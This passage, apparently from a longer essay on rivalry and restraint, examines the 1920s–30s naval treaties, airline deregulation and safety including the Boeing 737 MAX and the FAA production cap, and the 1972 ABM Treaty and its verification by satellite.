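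The definition of weight made violations even harder to detect. "Standard displacement" included crew, ammunition and stores but left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers. A ship at sea always carried fuel, so an observer who saw one sitting low in the water could not tell whether it exceeded the limit or just had full tanks.

Navies used this latitude. The United States declared its carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons, the most the treaty allowed, but they displaced about 36,000. It relied on an at best generous reading of a clause that let navies add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to existing ships. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers went well over the 10,000-ton limit for ships of their type, and Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers were much heavier than their declared 8,500 tons. According to Baird Maritime's *Book Review* of Robert Stern's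 *The Battleship Holiday*, all the powers bent the rules to some degree.

Buckley blames the lack of verification for both minor and serious violations, and dates most of the serious ones to the 1930s. An extra battleship would have mattered far more than an extra thousand tons in a cruiser, but no signatory secretly built one while the treaty was in force. Weak verification did the most damage where the treaty limited features that outsiders could not see.

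### What the treaty stopped

The final lists left Britain 22 capital ships, the United States 18 and Japan 10, the same numbers that The Spectator (1921) had reported from Hughes's proposal. The number of ships actually scrapped was therefore probably close to the 66 he proposed, though the three powers exchanged a few ships during the bargaining. About 73% of the tonnage the United States offered to scrap was in unfinished ships.

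The treaty had a much clearer effect on new construction. Apart from the two ships it allowed Britain, none of the three largest navies laid down a capital ship between the conference and the end of 1936. Japan then laid down the *Yamato* in 1937, at more than 60,000 tons, so the size limit had evidently kept it from building larger ships.

The treaty's effect on spending was less impressive. American naval appropriations stayed at around $350 million a year through the 1920s. The historian William Braisted suggested to Buckley that the money saved on battleships went to aircraft carriers and naval aviation. The treaty probably prevented a steep increase, since completing the old programme would have cost a great deal. In Britain, the ten-year assumption of 1919 led to severe cuts, so the treaty was not the only cause of savings there.

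### Cruisers and aircraft carriers

Hughes had treated capital-ship tonnage as a measure of a whole navy and expected smaller warships to be limited in the same proportion. France, offended by its low ratio, accepted it only if the treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain did not want a limit on cruisers either, since it had an empire to protect, but France's objection meant that Britain did not have to say so.

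The treaty limited each smaller warship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Navies treated these limits as targets for their new "treaty cruisers", and Britain and Japan started large programmes almost at once. Japan's heavy cruisers were faster and more heavily gunned than their American counterparts, and its navy saw them as substitutes for battleships, as Asada writes in a later book that Costlow quotes. The United States built eight heavy cruisers by the end of the decade and completed ten lighter ones from the 1916 programme. The treaty had displaced competition from battleships to cruisers, and arms negotiators met the same problem in the 1970s, when limits on missile launchers led to more warheads on each missile.

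The treaty encouraged aircraft carriers more directly, at a time when navies could not build battleships. It normally limited carriers to 27,000 tons, but to save money, each power could convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, for example, had begun as battle cruisers. The treaty also classed all existing carriers as experimental, so navies could replace them at any age.

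The political scientist Hedley Bull later used this history to warn American and Soviet negotiators that limits on one weapon can stimulate others. But the treaty may have slowed carrier development in some places. The historian Geoffrey Till, whom Costlow also quotes, found that the British Admiralty hesitated to ask for more carriers or aircraft while politicians hoped for deeper naval cuts. Aircraft were improving quickly, and navies would surely have built carriers without a treaty, though perhaps later and with less money.

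The shift in competition from battleships to cruisers did not cancel the pause in battleship building. A 10,000-ton cruiser weighed less than a third as much as a new battleship and could not fight one on equal terms, so the powers were still competing, but at a lower level.

### From Geneva to Japan's withdrawal

In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the powers to Geneva to extend the ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy declined. Britain said it needed 50 to 70 cruisers of various sizes. The Americans had come to reduce fleets and had far fewer cruisers, so parity at that level would have required an expensive building programme. Naval experts led the talks, which collapsed after six weeks. Coolidge then asked Congress for 15 more heavy cruisers, which it authorised in 1929.

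The London treaty of 1930 did better, with Britain, Japan and the United States accepting limits on all their smaller warships and agreeing to scrap nine more capital ships between them. Article 1, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the ban on laying down replacement battleships to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept the limits on smaller ships, so Britain insisted on an escape clause. If either country built enough to threaten one of the other three, the threatened power could build more, and the remaining two could then expand in proportion.

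Japan won more than 60% in smaller warships, and the Americans still had to spend more than a billion dollars to reach their own ceilings, but the treaty remained unpopular with admirals. Critics in the Senate complained that Britain had outwitted the United States twice. In Japan the treaty violently divided the navy, where many officers had resented the ratio from the beginning. On the day Japan accepted 60%, Admiral Katō Kanji had shouted, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now." A ratio is easy to negotiate and count, but the weaker navy's officers see in it, every year, exactly how inferior they are supposed to be.

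The long pause also meant that all three navies would have reason to start building at about the same time, just as the treaties ran out. By Buckley's count, 31 of their 45 capital ships would be more than 20 years old in 1936 and so eligible for replacement.

Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. Two years' notice from any party ended the agreement for all, so the limits lapsed on 31 December 1936. At a last conference in London, Japan demanded parity and the Americans refused. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in March 1936 that dropped the ratios but kept limits on the size of ships. It also provided for an exchange of information about construction, according to the preamble in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. But Japan was not a party, and escape clauses allowed the signatories to respond to Japanese building,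 so the restraint did not last long.

### Did the treaties help?

Several historians think the treaties achieved a real pause. According to the publisher's description of Hall's *Britain, America and Arms Control, 1921-37*, they controlled competition in the strategic weapons of the time and eased the transfer of leadership from Britain to the United States. The naval historian John Jordan denies that the Washington treaty was disastrous for any signatory, according to StrategyPage's review of his *Warships After Washington*.

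Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, objects that the treaty mostly ratified decisions that governments had already taken. He is right that all three wanted to economise, but, as in the two-firm example, each navy could safely hold back only if its rivals did too. Tokyo's reply to Katō is good evidence of this, because the officials who sent it expected a failed conference to bring more building, even though they knew that Japan could not pay for its existing plans. The treaty probably allowed each government to stop a programme that was already shaky and to defend that decision at home.

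The political scientist Emily Goldman puts more weight on diplomacy. Her *Sunken Treaties* (1994) distinguishes arms control that is part of a political settlement from arms control that only sets technical limits. The Washington conference was of the first kind. A separate treaty ended an alliance between Britain and Japan that the Americans disliked, and another promised equal access to trade with China. During the conference, Japan also agreed to return the province of Shantung to Chinese political control and to withdraw its troops from Siberia.

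The later conferences dealt only with ships. Senator David Reed, one of the American negotiators in 1930, said, "We did not want any political arrangement whatsoever in the treaty." Buckley considers leaving out political arrangements the great mistake of the later talks, although he doubts that the Washington agreements ever amounted to the organised "system" that Goldman and others describe. His argument explains the timing well, since Japan's actions in Manchuria, less than ten years after Washington, broke the political bargain before any country formally left the naval one. But better diplomacy in 1930 might not have saved the limits. Buckley thinks that upholding equal access in China was beyond American power, and the Great Depression was undermining the governments and trade on which cooperation depended.

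The harshest judgement is that the treaties weakened the powers that kept them. In *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), which Costlow quotes, Robert Gordon Kaufman notes that American naval building did not keep pace with Japan's between 1921 and 1938. In his view, American restraint did not lead Japan to reciprocate and may have tempted it into an unrestricted race. Congress was reluctant to pay for new ships that the next conference might limit or scrap. The naval historian John Maurer adds that Britain and the United States rearmed too slowly after the system broke down, which gave Japan an incentive to strike before they caught up. A Japanese government paper of September 1941 supports his argument, warning that American naval preparations would overtake Japan's after the following autumn.

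Kaufman has a strong point about political expectations, but the treaties did not require the United States to fall as far behind as it did. Three administrations chose not to build up to the limits, and Buckley estimates that the country could have afforded to spend at least another $100 million a year on its navy. The Americans also may not have been safer without the treaty. The programmes of 1921, if completed, would have given Japan 90% of American capital-ship tonnage, compared with the 60% it accepted. The limits had ended almost five years before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, which was enough time to build a battleship.

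## Airline competition and aircraft safety in the United States, 1938 to 2026

The naval treaties limited what each rival could build. In American aviation, Congress went further and let a federal board decide which airlines could compete, where they could fly and what they could charge. Congress removed those controls in 1978, after forty years, but kept the safety rules. If competition pushes airlines to skimp on safety, accidents should then have become more common, or at least declined more slowly.

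### The Acts of 1938 and 1978

The *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) regulated the airline business and aviation safety under separate titles. The economic title required an airline to obtain a certificate of "public convenience and necessity", file its fares and keep to them, and get approval before merging with another airline. Under the safety title, the government licensed pilots and mechanics and issued three kinds of certificate for aircraft. A type certificate covers a design, a production certificate covers a factory's ability to build copies of it, and an airworthiness certificate covers one particular aircraft. All three still exist, and Boeing later had trouble with each.

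A five-member authority handled economic regulation, and a three-member board, which included an airline pilot, handled air safety, according to Time's *Transport*. The two roles overlapped from 1940, when the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes but also wrote safety rules and investigated accidents, according to Navasarkian (2022) in *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector*. The agency that is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took over the safety rules in 1958. Congress also wanted these bodies to promote aviation, and the Soviet nuclear industry would also combine regulation with promotion.

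The board was slow to let airlines compete. Continental waited eight years for permission to fly between Denver and San Diego, and then sued. In *Fear of Flying?*, a review of research on airline safety, the MIT economist Nancy Rose (1991) notes that airlines competed on service because they could not undercut each other's fares. This displacement of competition from fares to service was expensive, because in the early 1970s only about half the seats on a typical flight were filled.

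The 1978 Airline Deregulation Act made entry much easier. A new applicant still had to be "fit, willing, and able" to fly a route but no longer had to show that the public needed the service, according to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*. The Civil Aeronautics Board lost its power over fares and closed at the end of 1984. The FAA continued to license pilots, certify aircraft and run air traffic control. Congress was worried about safety and ordered a report on it, which the Department of Transportation delivered in 1980 as *The Effect of the Airline Deregulation Act*.

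### Accident rates before and after deregulation

By Rose's count, large American airlines had 54% fewer accidents per million flights in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before, and deaths also fell. An "accident" here is an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft.

| Measure | Under economic regulation | After deregulation |
|---|---|---|
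| Passenger's risk of death per domestic jet flight | 1 in 2.5 million (1971–78) | 1 in 7.4 million (1979–86) |
| Fatal accidents per year | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Passenger deaths per year | 168.2 | 121.9 |

The first row comes from a 1989 study by Barnett and Higgins that Rose reviews, and the other two come from the Cato Institute's *Airline Safety Debate*. The yearly counts understate the improvement because traffic was growing quickly.

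Accident rates had been falling since the 1950s, largely because of better technology, so these figures do not show that competition made flying safer. A more useful test is whether the decline slowed after deregulation. Rose fitted a trend to accident rates from 1955 to 1977 and found that later rates stayed close to it. When she added a term for deregulation to data running to 1990, its effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rates in the last four years were slightly above the trend, but four years are too few to tell a real change from chance.

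Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) report in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's figures for the 1980s, though it may reflect data from the 1990s. In 1997 the FAA put many commuter airlines under the rules for large carriers, which changed what the official series counted. Most accidents also kill nobody, so the total can rise while deaths fall. From February 2009 until January 2025, no large American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. By then mergers had left four airlines with most of the market. Safety improved both when competition was increasing in the 1980s and when it was decreasing in the 2010s, so the number of competitors seems unlikely to be the main influence.

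The causes of accidents are also evidence against a general cut in maintenance. Oster and Zorn's 1989 study, which Rose describes, compared 1970–78 with 1979–85 and found that accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%, more than accidents as a whole. Another study, which used engine records from seven airlines, found that engines went longer between workshop visits but were no more likely to shut down.

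The evidence on new airlines is more mixed. Barnett and Higgins estimated that the risk of death after 1978 was 1 in 11.8 million flights on established carriers and 1 in 870,000 on new ones. Together with the overall figure, this implies that the newcomers made about 5% of the flights and accounted for about 40% of the risk. But only three of the 19 newcomers had any passenger deaths, in one crash each, so one crash more or fewer would have changed the result greatly. Most studies that counted all accidents found no significant difference between new and established airlines, and one found that newcomers had fewer than half as many accidents as comparable established airlines.

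Deregulation also led jet airlines to leave many small towns to commuter airlines, whose passengers died about three times as often per boarding as jet passengers. The gap was smaller on the routes jet airlines gave up, because larger and safer commuter airlines usually took them over and made fewer stops. Rose estimates the risk on those routes at 0.87 deaths per million trips by commuter airline, compared with 0.60 by jet and about 2 by car. The FAA had tightened its commuter rules in 1978, requiring better training, maintenance and equipment, and the commuter death rate then fell by more than half. That fall is better evidence for safety standards than any in the record for fare controls.

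Cheaper tickets also led people to fly instead of drive. This prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year, according to one estimate. Rose thinks that figure is implausibly large, but calculates that even a fifth of the effect would save more than 300 lives a year, more than the number of airline passengers killed in any of the previous ten years.

### Rose's study of profits and accidents

An industry can become safer on average while some of its firms take more risks. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) tested whether an airline has more accidents after a poor financial year, using data on 35 large scheduled carriers from 1957 to 1986. She measured profit by operating margin, which is profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue.

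Accidents are rare and come in whole numbers, so she used a Poisson model, the standard tool for counts of rare events:

expected accidents = departures × exp(*b* × last year's operating margin + other factors)

The other factors included the average length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, whether it flew in Alaska, and the year. Using the previous year's margin lowers the risk of confusing cause and effect, since an accident can reduce profits.

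Rose's main estimate of *b* was −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, was associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 instead of 3.42 per million departures. The estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The association was larger and clearer when she compared each airline with its own long-run average, which makes it less likely that it arises simply because good managers produce both profits and safety.

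She then divided the carriers by size. The table converts her coefficients into the approximate change that follows a rise of one percentage point in the margin.

| Size of carrier | Accidents, main model | Accidents, each airline against its own average | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −2.3% | −2.8% | −4.2% |
| Medium | −0.9% | −1.8% | −2.7% |
| Large | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.7% |

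None of the figures in the first column is distinguishable from zero. In the second column, the figures for small and medium carriers are distinguishable from zero, but the accident data are too sparse to prove that the figures differ by carrier size. The data on incidents, which are hazards that stop short of an accident, do show a clear difference. Incidents are far more common than accidents, but airlines differ in how faithfully they report them. To explain this difference between carrier sizes, Rose suggests that large carriers may be able to borrow more easily in bad years, or that the FAA may watch them more closely. In either case, inspectors would do well to spend more time on small airlines that are losing money.

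Later studies mostly support a link between profits and safety, though they disagree about its form. Raghavan and Rhoades also found the link strongest among small regional carriers. In *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, Khadivar, Murphy and Walker (2024) studied 372 carriers from 70 countries and found that profitable airlines had fewer accidents. *Are Unprofitable Airlines More Likely to Be Unsafe?* (2023), a student project at the University of Essex, applied a version of Rose's model to 40 American carriers from 2010 to 2019. Higher margins were associated with fewer accidents at small and medium airlines but more at large ones, much as in Rose's incident data.

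Two results fit less well with Rose's. *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry* (Wang, Hofer and Dresner, 2013) modelled safety spending directly and found that it reduced accidents, but that an airline's finances affected neither its spending nor its accidents. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found the highest accident risk at airlines close to their profit targets, according to BYU. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its target, accidents became about 7% less likely. If he is right, the danger comes less from weak finances than from a profit target just within reach, and a linear model like Rose's would capture only part of the effect.

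### How both findings can be true

Rose's estimates show why the effect of financial pressure is barely visible in the industry's accident record. In one version of her model, the accident rate falls by about 7% a year regardless of what airlines earn, or about 51% over ten years. If deregulation had permanently cut every airline's operating margin by five percentage points, accidents would have been about 5% more frequent than otherwise by her main estimate, and the ten-year decline would have been 48% instead of 51%. With the larger estimate for small carriers, the decline would still have been about 44%.

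The five-point loss is only an assumption. Rose points out that her results don't settle the case for or against deregulation, because that would require knowing how much deregulation changed profits. Protected fares did not guarantee high profits, since airlines spent much of the money competing for passengers in other ways. To use limits on competition as a safety policy, the government would also have to make sure airlines spent the extra income on safety, so requiring the maintenance and training is more direct.

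Airlines seldom compete on safety. The economist Ian Savage argues that market failures leave the mainstream airlines offering much the same level of safety. Passengers can see the price of a ticket but not the state of an engine, just as steamboat passengers could not see the state of a boiler. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it for two weeks, but most of the effect was gone within eight weeks. Investors reacted more strongly to an earlier DC-10 crash, at Chicago in 1979. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value in four days and another 10% when the FAA grounded the aircraft. A regulator's power to ground an aircraft may therefore discipline a manufacturer more than its reputation with passengers does.

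### The Boeing 737 MAX

By the 2000s only Boeing and Airbus were building large airliners in significant numbers. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with engines that would burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken much longer to develop. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing jets for years, ordered 260 from Airbus. The next month Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, which updated a 1960s design with new engines.

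The larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in certain steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In its final form, MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly after the pilots had corrected it, so one faulty sensor could force an otherwise sound aircraft into a dive.

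Competition had a particularly clear effect on training. Airlines did not want to pay for simulator sessions for pilots who already flew the 737, and Boeing had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. MCAS did not appear in the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

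A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, although it estimated in one analysis that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. China grounded the MAX first and did not let it fly again until 2023, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*. The FAA grounded it two days after China did and cleared it to fly again in November 2020.

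Boeing employees had done much of the FAA's checking of the MAX. The agency has long let manufacturers' staff make certification findings on its behalf, because it cannot employ enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner. From 2009 Boeing selected and managed these staff itself, and they came to handle most of the MAX's certification plans. In 2020 a House committee blamed pressure to compete with the A320neo and the divided loyalties of the employees who did the FAA's work. Their position resembled that of the steamboat inspectors of 1838, who depended on fees from the owners whose boats they inspected.

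Competition cannot fully explain the 737 MAX crashes, because Airbus was in the same race and its A320neo had no comparable disaster. But Airbus had moved first, with a design that had more room under the wing for large engines. Boeing was in danger of being left behind, which was the stronger motive for haste in the two-firm example. Delegating certification work to manufacturers does not fully explain the crashes either, since the practice was already common during the long decline in accidents. It seems to have been most dangerous where a safety finding threatened something Boeing had promised its customers.

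### The 2020 reform law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act still lets manufacturers' employees act on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA must now approve each one, and the manufacturer may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose systems that, like MCAS, can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates any findings on critical features.

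New versions of the MAX have since been slow to win approval. Boeing won certification for the smallest and largest, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, only in 2026, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Won't Increase MAX Production Rate Again This Year, Ortberg Says* (2026). The new law is probably one of several reasons, as Boeing also had to redesign part of the engine's anti-icing system.

The law dealt mainly with approving designs, but the next serious failure happened on the assembly line. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, though nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the plug so that others could repair faulty rivets, then put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. They had made no record of removing it.

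### The cap on production

Later that month the FAA barred Boeing from increasing production of the MAX beyond 38 aircraft a month. Fines and inspections raise the penalty for rushing, but a cap on output also removes much of the reward for it, because a factory gains little from finishing early if it may not build more. That reward was large, since Boeing had unfilled orders for 4,654 aircraft of the 737 family at the end of October 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Boeing livre 524 avions commerciaux sur les dix premiers mois de 2026* (2026), or more than eight years of work at 47 a month. The cap also left a gap because it did not restrict Airbus.

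| Date | Monthly limit | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 38 | The door-plug failure |
| October 2025 | 42 | FAA inspections of the production lines and a review of Boeing's readiness |
| May 2026 | 47 | A trial of Boeing's production system at 47, then a final "capstone review" with the FAA |

In 2024, Boeing and the FAA agreed to track six measures of the factory's condition, including workers' proficiency, parts shortages, hours spent on rework, and the number of unfinished jobs when an aircraft left the factory. The last was especially relevant to the door plug, because a supplier's defective rivets had reached Boeing's assembly line. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* quotes the FAA as saying its inspectors had conducted "extensive reviews" for the increase to 47. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, plans further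 increases of five aircraft, about six months apart.

The approved rate is still 47 a month, but Boeing has not been able to sustain it. Ortberg said on 27 October 2026 that the company expected to stabilise production at 47 in 2027 and reach 52 late that year, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026). The main obstacle is a shortage of wings. Boeing delivered 395 MAX jets in the first ten months of 2026, or fewer than 40 a month. Deliveries can differ from production, but the factory and its suppliers now seem to limit output more than the FAA does. The same was true in 2024, when quality problems and a strike kept production below 38 for most of the year.

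Other evidence on quality is favourable but limited. Ortberg reported a 40% improvement in rework in final assembly since the start of 2025. That is Boeing's own figure, and it covers defects that workers found and fixed, so it leaves out undetected ones like the missing bolts. The FAA provided more independent evidence in July 2026 when, after an eight-month review, it restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*).

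Ortberg has also said that the main factory, at Renton near Seattle, cannot build 57 aircraft a month "with our current safety and quality processes", although Boeing once hoped to reach that rate there. The company has opened a fourth assembly line, in Everett, to provide the extra capacity. It is hard to know how much of this change the cap caused, because Boeing also replaced its senior leaders after the door-plug failure and faced closer inspection.

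## Two arms treaties of 1972

The FAA can send inspectors into Boeing's factories because Boeing has to obey American law, but during the Cold War neither superpower could inspect the other without its consent. Until the late 1980s the Soviet Union accepted no treaty that put inspectors on its territory. The two governments still signed two arms treaties in the spring of 1972. The Biological Weapons Convention, which they and many other countries signed on 10 April, banned a whole class of weapons but provided no way to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which they signed on 26 May together with a five-year freeze on missile launchers, limited objects large enough to photograph from space. The Soviet Union broke both treaties. Its one serious breach of the ABM Treaty was a radar station, while its breach of the biological convention was a secret programme that employed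 tens of thousands of people.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control usually fails mainly because monitoring strong enough to prove that a state is complying may also help an enemy attack that state. The treaties of 1972 are a useful test because they involved the same main rivals in the same year but very different weapons.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed that every country hand over its dangerous nuclear work to an international authority. The authority would control the raw materials, run or license the plants, and search for secret ones. No country could use a veto to escape punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

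Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy every existing one within three months, then settle how inspection would work. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its own research while the Americans kept their bombs and had a large say in deciding when inspection was good enough. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

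*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several try to explain why the Baruch Plan failed. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War hostility, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Better terms might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch presented it.

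One possible solution was to disarm in stages. In 1959 the Soviet Union told the United Nations that inspectors were necessary but that, until disarmament was complete, a rival could use what the inspectors learned against the country they inspected. As Coe and Vaynman recount, it proposed increasing inspection as countries disarmed. Nothing came of the proposal, but the Soviet Union had described the difficulty accurately.

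### Why missile defences lead to more missiles

By the 1960s each superpower relied on deterrence, the threat that enough of its warheads would survive an attack and reach the attacker's territory. An anti-ballistic missile system weakens that threat by firing interceptors at incoming warheads. The other side's simplest response is to build more warheads.

Suppose a country wants 200 warheads to reach their targets, and its rival builds 100 interceptors. If each interceptor stops a warhead half the time, 50 extra warheads would restore the threat. But nobody can be sure how well interceptors work until there is a war, so a cautious planner assumes every interceptor will stop a warhead and adds 100. If the interceptors then stop only 50 of the 300 warheads, 250 get through, and the rival faces more destruction than if it had built no defence.

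A defence also works best against a force that a surprise attack has already reduced, so building one can look like preparation for a first strike even if the country only wants protection.

The United States reacted in much this way when the Soviet Union began to build interceptors around Moscow. It developed missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, partly to overwhelm the defence. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to agree to limit defences. Kosygin found it strange to restrict weapons that saved lives instead of those that took them. Soviet leaders later changed their minds, partly because the United States had begun its own interceptor programme. That programme was expensive and unpopular, and the Senate came within one vote of stopping it in 1969.

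### The terms of the missile agreements

The ABM Treaty let each country defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States finished a site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months, because Congress did not think it was worth the cost.

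A hundred interceptors could not stop an attack by more than a thousand missiles, so both countries remained vulnerable, as the negotiators intended. The treaty also banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It restricted large radars because a nationwide defence would need them and they took years to build. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of a country and face outward, so that they could detect an attack but were less useful for guiding interceptors over the interior.

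The separate freeze, known as the Interim Agreement, stopped both countries from building more fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. It also capped launchers on submarines, but it did not limit bombers, where the Americans were ahead, or warheads.

### Satellites and the joint commission

The United States had proposed a similar freeze in 1964, to be verified by inspectors, but the talks had failed. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials privately doubted they could accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American warheads and the devices that helped them get past defences. By 1972 the United States was willing to rely on satellites, which could dependably count silos and submarines but not missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers.

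Coe and Vaynman attribute the change mostly to satellites. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, but after 1964 the pictures improved in quality and coverage and officials trusted them more, which made it possible to verify a freeze. Soviet leaders also had more reason to want a freeze in 1972, when they had more land-based missiles than the United States. A freeze in 1964 would have left them far behind, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote.

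Both agreements of May 1972 referred to satellites and other remote sensors as "national technical means". Each country promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide its forces from them. Without these promises, a country could have blocked verification by concealing its forces with roofs and camouflage.

Photographs can be ambiguous, so the two governments also created a Standing Consultative Commission, which usually met in Geneva twice a year and kept its discussions private. It worked out procedures for dismantling old launchers and heard complaints. American officials complained in the 1970s that the Soviet Union seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, and the tests soon stopped. Soviet officials objected to shelters that hid American silos during construction work, and the United States changed the shelters. In 1976 the Soviet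 side admitted that it had missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers, then finished dismantling them.

The commission could not judge or punish anyone. It was useful because it let each side explain itself without a public quarrel. Each government had a reason to satisfy the other, since either could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice.

### More warheads on the same launchers

The United States kept its land-based missiles within the freeze while doubling the number of warheads they carried. The new Minuteman III missile carried three warheads, and by 1975 the Air Force had put it in 550 of the 1,054 silos.

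| American land-based missiles | Launchers | Warheads on each | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with one warhead | 1,054 | 1 | 1,054 |
| After 550 conversions: older missiles | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| After 550 conversions: Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| After 550 conversions: all missiles | 1,054 | | 2,154 |

The number of launchers did not change, but the number of warheads rose by 104%. The Navy added even more by putting missiles with about ten warheads each on most of its missile submarines. The Soviet Union first flight-tested multiple warheads in 1973 and began to deploy them about two years later. Its missiles were larger, and the biggest could carry ten warheads.

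This was displacement, but it began before the freeze. The United States had tested multiple warheads in 1968 and deployed the first in 1970. The freeze allowed this race to continue. The ABM Treaty removed the best argument for multiple warheads, since Moscow's defences could no longer grow, but the conversions still went ahead.

A ban on missiles with multiple warheads was conceivable in 1970, before the Soviet Union had tested one. The United States offered a ban that required on-site inspection, which it knew the Soviet Union would refuse. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing. The Americans could not verify such a ban, and it would have let the Soviet Union catch up. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would reject them and that the United States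 would keep the moral high ground. Henry Kissinger, who led the American diplomacy, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what multiple warheads would lead to.

Missiles with several warheads also made a first strike more tempting. If an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo, it uses up two single-warhead missiles for each missile it destroys. With three warheads each, two missiles can destroy three, and with ten, one missile can destroy five. In the 1920s navies had turned from battleships to weaker ships, but here the competition moved to something more dangerous than what the agreement limited.

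### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the end of the treaty

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from any border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The ABM Treaty did not allow an early-warning radar to be placed and pointed this way. The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have been legal. The commission could not settle the dispute, and the Reagan administration made the radar its main example of Soviet cheating.

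Soviet planners had apparently wanted to close a gap in their warning network and put the radar inland because a legal site in the far north-east would have cost much more. A group from Congress visited the unfinished building in 1987 and judged it poorly suited to guiding interceptors. Two years later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to tear it down. Verification had worked in the sense that satellites found the violation years before the radar could operate, but it took another six years and a new Soviet leadership to get an admission.

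George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, arguing that the country needed protection from small attacks by states such as North Korea. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002 and ended the treaty. The next day, Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never come into force.

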